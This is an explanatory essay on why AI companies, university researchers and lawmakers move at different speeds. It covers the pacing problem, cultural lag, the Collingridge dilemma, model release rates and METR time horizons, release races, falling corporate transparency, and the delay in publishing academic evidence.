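# Why AI companies, universities and lawmakers move at different speeds, and what that does to AI governance

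## The pacing problem and where the idea comes from

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to oversee it. In artificial intelligence, for example, the American company Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 has the date 14 May 2025 in its identifier. The date in the identifier of its successor, Opus 4.1, is less than three months later, and Anthropic withdrew Opus 4 from its own services on 15 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The European Union's AI Act has moved more slowly. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on 21 April 2021, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems (AI in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, or in regulated products) will begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's June 2026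 press notice *Artificial Intelligence*. That is about six times as long as the period between the date in Opus 4's identifier and its withdrawal.

Companies, universities and lawmakers play different roles in AI governance. Companies build the systems and hold most of the information about them, including training data, internal test results and records of how customers use the product. University researchers, who are not selling the systems, supply evidence about them. Lawmakers, a term that here includes legislatures, agencies and courts, make binding rules.

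AI companies, universities and lawmakers depend on one another. A legislature that wants to know whether a system is dangerous must either trust the maker's tests or wait for outside ones. Outside researchers can usually study a model only while its maker offers it, unless the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring a model. If companies retire models before universities can finish studying them, lawmakers may lack evidence even if they work quickly themselves.

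### The argument of 2011

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that technology was speeding up while legal institutions were slowing down. The editors had nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and computing in mind. Gary Marchant is a law professor at Arizona State University, and his co-editors came from its engineering school and its school of letters and sciences.

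To support the first half of his argument, Marchant collected growth curves. Moore's law is the best known. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. He afterwards revised this to every 18 to 24 months. GenBank, a database of DNA sequences, grew from 606 entries in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. The number of internet host computers grew from 213 in 1981 to about 542 million in 2008. The smallest detail a CT brain scanner could show shrank from about 4 millimetres in 1972 to 0.06 millimetres in 1999.

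These figures show exponential growth in technical inputs such as transistors and gene sequences. Whether legal problems grew as well is a matter of judgement, because a chip with twice the transistors may raise no new legal questions.

On the legal side, Marchant began with laws whose drafters had assumed that circumstances would not change. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that areas with dirtier air faced stricter requirements, on a scale tied to the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The Act also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the form of the limit, so the scale no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. The problem arose without any startling invention, because Congress had required the reviews but had not provided for a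 change in the limit.

He also argued that the institutions had slowed down. Legislatures can deal with only a fraction of the subjects before them, often turn to one only after a disaster, and may not come back to it for decades. American agencies had to produce more and more analysis to satisfy Congress and survive lawsuits. Scholars who complain of "ossification" claim that this added procedure and court review have made rulemaking slow and rigid. Courts follow precedent by design, and a single case can run for years. In 2001 the federal appeals court in the Microsoft antitrust case remarked that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, an eternity in the computer industry.

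This half of the case rests on examples and the opinions of specialists in each field. Marchant acknowledged that researchers still disputed the extent and causes of ossification, and he had no curve showing the pace of legal change to compare with the curves for technology.

If the argument is right, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules at all. Marchant's 2011 examples of this legal void included genetic testing, embryonic stem cell research, new surveillance technologies and internet privacy.

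Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the volume, argued that the gap matters because of how law works. Judges, legislators and regulators all match principles to facts, so an official who misunderstands the facts will apply even a good principle badly. He also gave two reasons for officials not to wait until a product nears the market, though he took seriously the argument that until then the law could limit itself to matters such as the consent of research subjects. Officials who start learning late may hold up the product while they catch up. Worse, by then the design may have "locked in", meaning that so many other systems connect to it that changing it is difficult or impossible.

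Marchant and colleagues also proposed remedies, including expiry dates for statutes and mandatory reviews, and conceded that rules can come too early. Others reject the premise. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that rushed laws entrench established firms and suppress experimentation.

Marchant described the problem more broadly in an interview for ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). He defined it as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He added that regulators have traditionally asked whether a product is safe and whether it works, while newer technologies also raise questions about privacy, autonomy and the enhancement of human abilities. Regulation can therefore lag in scope as well as speed, since an agency with no power over privacy cannot address privacy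 problems by working faster.

### Cultural lag and the dilemma of control

The idea that rules trail behind machines is much older than the phrase "pacing problem". In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that in modern societies, material culture, such as factories and machines, usually changes before the laws, customs and institutions by which people adjust to it. He called this delay, which sometimes lasts many years, cultural lag.

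Ogburn tried to measure one such lag in American law on industrial accidents. Under the old common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence, and the employer could avoid liability by showing, for instance, that a fellow worker had caused the accident. This did little harm when workshops were small and accidents were few, but it did more as factories and railways spread. The states eventually adopted workmen's compensation laws, which paid injured workers almost automatically.

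No state had such a law in force before 1910, and nearly all the heavily industrial states had one by the end of 1915, so the end of the lag was easy to date. The start was harder to date because nobody had counted accidents in the early decades. Ogburn applied a later rate of about one death a year per thousand workers to the 3.5 million men in industrial work in 1870 and estimated 3,500 deaths that year. He concluded that the country had needed the new laws by some point between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century.

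The estimate relies on a borrowed accident rate, as Ogburn admitted, and on his view that compensation was the right remedy. His international comparison is perhaps more informative. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, a generation before the American states. Because similar machinery led to very different lags, much of the delay must have come from politics and legal tradition.

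Ogburn and Marchant both treated delay as the problem, but David Collingridge described one that acting faster would not solve by itself. The Collingridge dilemma, from his 1980 book, combines an information problem with a power problem. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know, but by then changing the technology takes a lot of time and money, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

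The information problem arises because many effects do not exist until people use a technology widely. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces these effects to the stage at which firms deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. The power problem arises from the same process, because a technology becomes harder to change as people and firms come to depend on it. Writers on the subject call this entrenchment. In 1900, a legislature would have had little evidence to guide limits on the harm from cars. By 1960 it would have had the evidence, but there would also have been suburbs, jobs and road networks that could not function without cars.

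The dilemma and the pacing problem need different solutions, though people often confuse them. A parliament that could pass any statute overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma because it would not know at first what to put in the statute.

Collingridge concluded that societies should prefer technologies whose mistakes they could afford to correct, not that governments should regulate early and strictly or give up. That meant keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still perform tolerably after someone makes an error, and favouring many small units over a few very large, expensive ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with these answers.

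### The kinds of rule

How far the law appears to lag depends partly on the kind of rule. Five kinds come up repeatedly in AI governance. The speeds below are rough, and exceptions are common.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Force | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone within its terms | Slow, often years, though a crisis can shorten this to weeks |
| Agency rule, or regulation | A government agency, using powers from a statute | Binds in the same way as a statute | Slow, often more than a year |
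| Technical standard | A standards body, largely through experts from industry | Voluntary, unless a law gives it weight | Middling to slow, since the experts must agree |
| Guidance | A regulator, explaining how it reads the law | Influential but not normally binding | Quick, often weeks or months |
| Court ruling | A judge or panel of judges | Binds the parties and, in common-law countries, lower courts in later cases | Slow, and only after somebody sues |

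The word "regulation" can confuse newcomers because it means different things in the European Union and the United States. In the EU it means a law that applies directly in every member state, such as the AI Act. In the US it means an agency rule. American regulations generally start with an act of Congress, and agencies use them to fill in a statute's specific requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013). The service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021) explains that a valid rule of this sort binds the public and the courts as fully as a statute does. Because rules have this force, the agency must normally publish a draft, take comments from the public and then issue the final text, a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking. People harmed by a rule can usually challenge it in court, according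 to a later edition of the overview.

Lawyers call statutes, agency rules and court rulings hard law because a court or agency can enforce them. Guidance, voluntary standards, codes of conduct and company pledges are soft law. Soft law is usually quicker to make because it binds nobody directly, so fewer people have the right or motive to delay it.

Rules that can be changed quickly cannot override higher-ranking laws that change slowly. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most foods contained traces of such chemicals. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency recognized the problem decades before Congress changed the law in 1996. They tried a workable solution,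 exempting trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the text.

A finished statute can also depend on lower-ranking rules that are not ready yet. The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, and firms that follow these European standards are presumed to comply with the law. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that businesses worried about the original August 2026 start date for the high-risk rules because there were too few standards and guidelines.

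### Regulatory lag

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology creating a need for a rule and a suitable rule applying in practice. It consists of recognition delay, before lawmakers notice the problem; decision delay, while they debate and adopt a rule; and application delay, between adoption and the day the rule takes effect. For AI, recognition delay depends heavily on what companies disclose and how soon university researchers publish. Lawmakers are responsible for most of the decision delay. Application delay often depends on standards bodies and on how long firms need to prepare.

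The division has a precedent in economics. In 1948 Milton Friedman split the lag in government attempts to steady the economy into the time from need to recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effects. His last interval extends beyond application delay, because a rule can be in force for years before it changes anyone's behaviour, and some rules never change it. Friedman noted that with good enough forecasters the recognition lag could be negative, because governments would act before the need arose, but he thought the record of economic forecasters ruled that out. Collingridge's information problem is a reason to expect the same of technology forecasters.

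Shortening one delay can lengthen another. If a legislature quickly passes a vague statute and leaves the hard questions to agencies and standards bodies, the time saved in passing it may be lost before the rule can apply. The total delay also depends on when one starts counting, which was Ogburn's difficulty with the accident figures. The dates when a law was adopted and began to apply are on record, but people can disagree about when a technology began to need a rule, and someone who thinks existing law already covers the case will find no lag at all.

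## What sets the speed of AI companies

Anyone who says that the law lags behind AI needs a measure of how fast AI is moving. People usually cite the time between model releases, the growth of computing capacity, or the length of the tasks that models can complete.

### How fast the technology is moving

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, replaced its flagship model seven times between August 2025 and November 2026, once every 67 days on average.

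| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The average depends on what counts as a new model. Including GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 coding model that the table leaves out, would cut it to 58 days. Counting only the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 would raise it to 392 days. Companies choose their own version numbers, and some steps are modest. Much of the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was in price. The newer model scored 5.2 points more on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches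 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

Releases across the industry have not sped up. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 notable models in 2025 and 98 in 2024. Epoch AI, the research group that supplies the list, keeps adding models to it, so a later edition could reverse this small fall.

Computing capacity has grown much more steeply. Stanford HAI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022, doubling every seven months. By the end of 2025 it was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The estimate is based on company revenues, financial disclosures and analysts' reports rather than a direct count of chips. It covers Nvidia and Google from 2022 but other makers only from 2024, so some of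 the growth may come from counting more makers. Doubling capacity also need not double what a model can do, and companies use many of these chips to answer customers' requests rather than to develop models.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to measure their ability directly. It pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is p = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b·log t)), where p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and a and b are numbers fitted to that agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons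 of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model may finish the task much faster than the expert.

Published doubling times for the horizon differ. METR (2026) reports that its original data, from March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months. Over a two-year legislative process, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the seven-month rate and 64-fold at the four-month rate.

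Recent models have tended to support the faster figure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before it, had reached about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

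The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In January it had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

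ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time of AI time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a steady doubling time need not reflect steady progress.

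Work inside companies is messier than any of these tasks, and METR cautions that its own tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's horizon with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI ability rather than from METR's own tests, so the gap is stronger evidence against extrapolation than against METR's measurements.

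Even so, progress has been speeding up in at least one leading company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is based on an investigation in which METR had unusual access to the company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research.

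### Why companies release early

A company pays for a model's chips and staff before the model earns anything, and the model earns less once a better or cheaper one appears, because customers can often switch easily. *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* (2026), a summary from the United Nations University, reports that six companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. On the leaderboard's Elo scale, a 25-point gap means that users would prefer the leading model to the sixth in about 54 out of 100 comparisons, so a company can lose its place if its next model is a few months late.

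Investors add to the pressure. Companies around the world invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, up 130% from 2024 (Lynch, 2026, *Inside the AI Index*). Much of this money pays for capacity before the revenue arrives, so a company that wants more investment has to show progress in the meantime. Listing shares makes that progress public. In its 2026 filing to list its shares, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic had included the threshold in a safety policy as a warning sign, but an investor could read the statement as good news about the product.

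Companies also compete for a limited number of researchers, who tend to want to work with the strongest models and the most chips. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year, according to Stanford HAI.

AI companies also move fast because they fear that a competitor will get there first. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public days after Anthropic had relaunched its model Fable 5 (Axios, *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent*, 2026). When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it described the model as better than Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Each company clearly compares itself with the other in public, though the close dates do not prove that one release caused another.

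Governments and companies make a similar argument about countries. An American company can say that if it slows down, a Chinese rival will take the lead, and companies use this argument when they lobby against new rules. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, as Lynch reports, and the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. Private investment in AI was 23 times larger in the United States than in China, but that excludes the large sums the Chinese government channels through state funds.

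### A race between two firms

A simple example from game theory shows how firms can end up racing even if all of them would rather go slower. Suppose firms A and B each have a new model ready, and each can release it now or test it for six more months. Customers will bring in $10 billion of profit over the period. If both firms release at the same time, now or later, they split this equally. If only one releases now, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Releasing now also costs a firm an expected $2 billion in repairs, lawsuits and lost reputation, which the extra testing would prevent.

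| Profit in billions of dollars | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| A releases now | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

When two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to release or wait, they can face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If B waits, A earns 6 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 3 by releasing and 2 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and earn 3, although both would have earned 5 by waiting. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the risks.

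Small changes to the numbers give a different kind of race. Suppose a firm releasing alone lacks the chips to serve everybody who wants its model, so it takes in $6.5 billion rather than $8 billion, while the late firm still gets only $2 billion. A still prefers to release if B releases, but if B waits, A now prefers to wait too, since releasing would earn it $4.5 billion rather than $5 billion. A's choice now depends on what it expects B to do, and firms that trusted each other would both wait. It is hard to tell from outside which situation real AI companies are in, because both can lead to early releases.

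The example considers only the two firms. Early release may harm people who never bought the product, and neither firm counts that harm unless it expects to pay for it. But a delay would take away some of the value consumers get from AI. Lynch reports an estimate that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026. Companies can also release a model to a limited group first. OpenAI gave such a group access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, 13 days before the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes multiple weeks of looking for weaknesses before the limited release.

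### What slows companies down

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, raises the cost of releasing early. In the example, releasing early is worth $3 billion to a firm whatever its rival does, so both firms would wait if the expected cost of doing so rose from $2 billion to more than $3 billion. In practice, a victim has to show that the model caused the harm, and a case can take years, by which time the company may have replaced the model several times. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest harms.

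Large customers also slow companies down. A bank that has built a process around one model has to test the process again when the model changes, so it values stability. According to UNU, competition has been shifting towards cost and reliability because the leading models are so close in ability. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, which means it was still changing the model shortly before release. Such complaints push a company to fix faults that its customers notice, but they do little about a dangerous ability that paying customers never use.

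Chips are a harder limit. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and new manufacturers would need specialised equipment, a lot of capital and decades of experience. A company short of chips can sometimes compensate with better data. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has about a ninetieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as xAI's Grok 4, and Stanford HAI calls their results on several benchmarks comparable. That overstates the similarity on one of them, a mathematics competition for school students, where the OLMo 3 model in Stanford HAI's chart scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%.

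Incidents have had less visible effect. Documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to UNU, though some of the rise may come from better reporting. OpenAI's release intervals in the following year show no sign of a pause.

In 2026 leading AI companies called for agreed limits on how far and how fast they develop their systems. Critics suspect that these companies want rules that would hold back newcomers. This is possible, but the example shows how a firm could also sincerely ask for a limit on itself. If an outside body fined firms a little over $1 billion for releasing early, both would wait, and each would earn $5 billion rather than $3 billion. If one firm promised to wait without such a fine, it would earn $2 billion while its rival earned $6 billion, which may help to explain why some companies have withdrawn safety pledges they made alone.

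An agreed limit would have to cover enough companies to matter. Two of the six at the top of the March leaderboard are Chinese, so a purely American agreement would leave out close rivals. Companies would also need to check on each other. Release dates are public, but training runs and internal use are much harder to see. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

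Rival companies would also have to agree on what to measure, and even one company's threshold can be disputed. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets its threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. In its filing, Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold, but Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had. Rivals with billions at stake would find more to dispute in a shared definition.

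### Why companies publish less

Lawmakers and outside researchers could judge such disputes better if they could see the evidence, but companies have been publishing less of it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on how much they disclose about matters such as their data, computing power and risks. Lynch reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and that the makers of the most capable models often disclosed the least. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came out without their training code.

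Competition is a large part of why AI companies withhold information. Publishing details of how a company trained its model could help rivals catch up, which would hurt only that company, while everybody would benefit from better oversight. The details regulators most want are often the ones rivals most want too. In METR's work on Anthropic, the company had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential details that might speed up its rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

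Competition does not fully explain the fall in the transparency score. The score had risen for two years before it fell, as UNU points out, and companies were competing hard then too. The average can also change because the index covers different companies or uses harder questions. Companies may also be disclosing less because they fear lawsuits, in which case stronger liability could both slow releases and reduce disclosure.

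When companies disclose less, officials notice problems later. Outside testing supplies some of the missing information, but it also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. It does not cover every release, and in May 2026 it had no figure for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest flagship.

### Releasing a model and using it

A new model changes little until people use it, and organisations adopt AI much more slowly than AI companies release new models. According to UNU, the AI Index found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in some form, including those that had barely begun. In most business functions, however, fewer than one in ten used AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

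METR's explanation of why its time horizons do not translate into automated jobs also helps explain the delay. Most jobs involve working with other people, rely on knowledge that a newcomer lacks, and have no automatic test of success. An organisation has to reorganise its work before it can hand over such tasks to AI.

Slow adoption gives regulators more time to address harms that grow with use. If biased hiring software spreads through an industry over several years, an agency can study the first employers to use it and write a rule before most others adopt it. Regulators may have similar time to respond to AI agents in ordinary offices.

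Regulators have less time when individuals can adopt a product without asking an organisation. Lynch reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, though it reached only 28.3% in the United States. Four in five American high school and college students now use it for schoolwork. Only half of middle and high schools have a policy on AI, and 6% of teachers say those policies are clear.

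Some harms can occur even when few people use a model. One attacker with a capable model can do serious damage, and AI agents' success rate on cybersecurity problems rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%, according to Lynch. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back once others have copied them. AI can also speed up research inside the company that built it, as METR found at Anthropic, and this effect can begin before the public has access to the model.

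## What sets the speed of university research

A company can test its own model for months before anyone outside sees it. University researchers usually start after the release, and they need money, permission, results and the approval of other academics before a journal will publish their findings. The time between testing a model and publishing the study is called publication lag, and it means that lawmakers who rely on published studies are often reading about models that companies have already replaced.

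### One study from start to finish

Suppose computer scientists at an American university want to know whether chatbots give tenants correct advice about eviction. They might apply for a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of the country's computing research. The NSF aims to answer most applicants within six months, but a group that is turned down may have to rewrite its proposal and wait again. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in the 2025 financial year the NSF's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

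Academics want grants for their careers as well as for the money. Allen and Taufer write from experience that universities often treat winning grants as a sign of excellence, which encourages researchers to study what agencies will fund rather than what they think matters most. Waiting for a grant delays a study, but it need not make the evidence older, because researchers can choose which chatbots to study after the money arrives.

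If the group wants to watch real tenants use the chatbots, it also needs approval from its university's ethics board, which can take weeks or months. A test that only puts a fixed list of questions to a chatbot usually doesn't need approval. The board has good reason to be careful, since people will blame it if a participant is harmed but not if a paper is late. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) names approval procedures as a possible cause of delay but has no data on how long they take.

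Researchers then run the experiment. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) surveyed researchers who work on foundation models, the large general models that underlie chatbots, and found a median project length of 123 days, typically with four people. Waiting for access to models or computing power can delay the start. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten schemes that offer academics such access and warns that a scheme may count an account as access even if the researchers cannot use it with the data they need, such as tenants' private records. The main incentive at this stage is novelty, because being the first to test a question usually brings more citations than repeating the test on next year's model.

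Finally, the group submits its paper to a journal, whose editor asks other researchers to review it, generally without pay. Among 545 journal articles on language models, Gabashvili found a median of 137 days between submission and online publication, and 25 articles took at least a year. The count starts when the publishing journal received the article, so it excludes any time spent at journals that had rejected it.

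Six months for the grant, 123 days for the project and 137 days for the journal add up to more than 14 months. At its recent average pace, OpenAI would replace its flagship model six times in that period. The total is rough, because the figures come from different groups of studies and many projects go ahead without a new grant. The research group loses little from the delay, because an assistant professor in the United States typically has about six years to earn tenure (a permanent post), and a paper on an outdated model still counts towards it.

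### How old the published evidence is

Three studies from 2026 measured how far research on AI lags behind the technology. Gabashvili collected 1,845 papers, published between 2023 and 28 November 2026, that tested general-purpose language models. The median paper came out 474 days, or 15.6 months, after the release of the newest model it tested. In 91% of the cases where Gabashvili could identify a successor to that model, the successor was already out when the paper was published.

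| Year | Median model age, all papers (days) | Journal articles | Preprints | Successor already out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 261 | 142 | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 | 504 | 226 | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 | 564 | 307 | 92% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 | 569 | 228 | 97% |

Some of the rise after 2023 was unavoidable. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so few papers published in 2023 could have tested an old chatbot. Gabashvili also took nearly all the papers from 2023 and 2024 from existing reviews, and most of the later ones from new searches. More than three quarters of the papers concern health. The result looks solid for that field, because a separate study of 5,343 medical papers by Kim, Landman and Sundaram, which Gabashvili cites, found the same median as Gabashvili's health papers, 14.2 months. The result is less certain for law, education or coding.

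Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 papers from the year to 17 July 2026 and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old, about nine months. The figure is lower than Gabashvili's largely because 14 of the 40 were preprints, posted online before peer review. For the 25 journal articles, the median was 395 days. Iacono picked the papers by hand for variety and coded them alone, so the sample cannot show what is typical of the whole field. Only seven of the 40 papers gave the exact version of the model tested, and only three clearly included a rerun of any test on a successor.

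A model's age does not show how much weaker it is than the best one available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) tried to measure that gap. It searched a large academic database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or coding. The study then used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many test results into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, it subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

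The median gap was 10.45 points and growing by about four points a year. A new generation within one model family, such as the step from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, added about 12 points on average, so the median paper was nearly a generation behind on the day of the test. Publication lag put it further behind. The gap was smallest in scientific reasoning, at about three points, and largest in education, at nearly 13.

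The estimated size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Fewer than one paper in five gave the date of its tests, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Assuming a full year between testing and publication lowered the overall figure to 3.83, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. The researchers who gave dates may be more careful than the others, or researchers may often test earlier than assumed, in which case more of the lag arises after the experiment and less from a poor choice of model. The gap stayed above zero under every assumption, so the evidence that it exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

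The study's other choices mattered less. It counted a plain mention of "ChatGPT" as an early version of GPT-3.5, and a more generous reading lowered the median to about nine points. Its search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in two subject areas where coverage was checked, but the missed papers seemed, if anything, to test slightly older models.

Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative findings about AI used weaker models than papers with positive ones, as they would if sceptics were picking easy targets. They found no significant difference. Researchers seem to fall behind regardless of what they conclude, and cost, access and habit are more likely explanations than bias, though Gringras and Salahshoor did not test any of these.

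### What preprints shorten

Posting a preprint removes the wait for a journal. In Gabashvili's data, the newest model in a preprint was a median of 218 days old, compared with 504.5 days in a journal article. That difference is about twice the 137 days a journal typically took, so peer review cannot account for all of it.

To see where the rest of the delay came from, Gabashvili compared the age of models when authors posted preprints with their age when authors submitted articles to journals. The median age at submission was already 299 days, before journals had added any delay. After adjusting for the year and for how the papers were found, Gabashvili estimated that the models in preprints were 109 days newer on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 66 to 152 days. This estimate is rough because the comparison covers different papers rather than two versions of the same ones, people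 in a hurry may be more likely to post preprints, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

Of the journal articles published after the release of a successor to the model they studied, 81% were also submitted after that release. Even if journals had reviewed every paper in a single day, fewer than one in five of these articles would have appeared before the successor. Most of the delay came earlier, while researchers were choosing a model, seeking approval, running tests, writing or trying other journals. Posting a preprint doesn't shorten those steps. Iacono found three preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

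AI may make papers faster to write. Iacono produced the audit in two days with help from GPT-5.6, but had no similar project done without AI for comparison, so the time saved is unknown. Faster writing can also lengthen the queue for review. Gartenberg and colleagues, cited by Gabashvili, found that the journal *Organization Science* received more submissions, and worse-written ones, after generative AI arrived.

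Preprints also reach officials before any reviewer has checked the methods, so a legislative aide who reads one gets newer evidence but has to judge its quality alone.

### When an old result still holds

An old result remains true of the model the researchers tested. Whether it applies more widely depends on the claim, and Iacono suggests judging each claim separately rather than judging the whole paper by its age. Rankings and statements about what AI can or cannot do go out of date fastest. Patterns of error may persist after the overall score improves. Findings about people and institutions, such as whether patients trust a chatbot or how a school reorganises its work around one, tend to last longer, although a better model can change those too.

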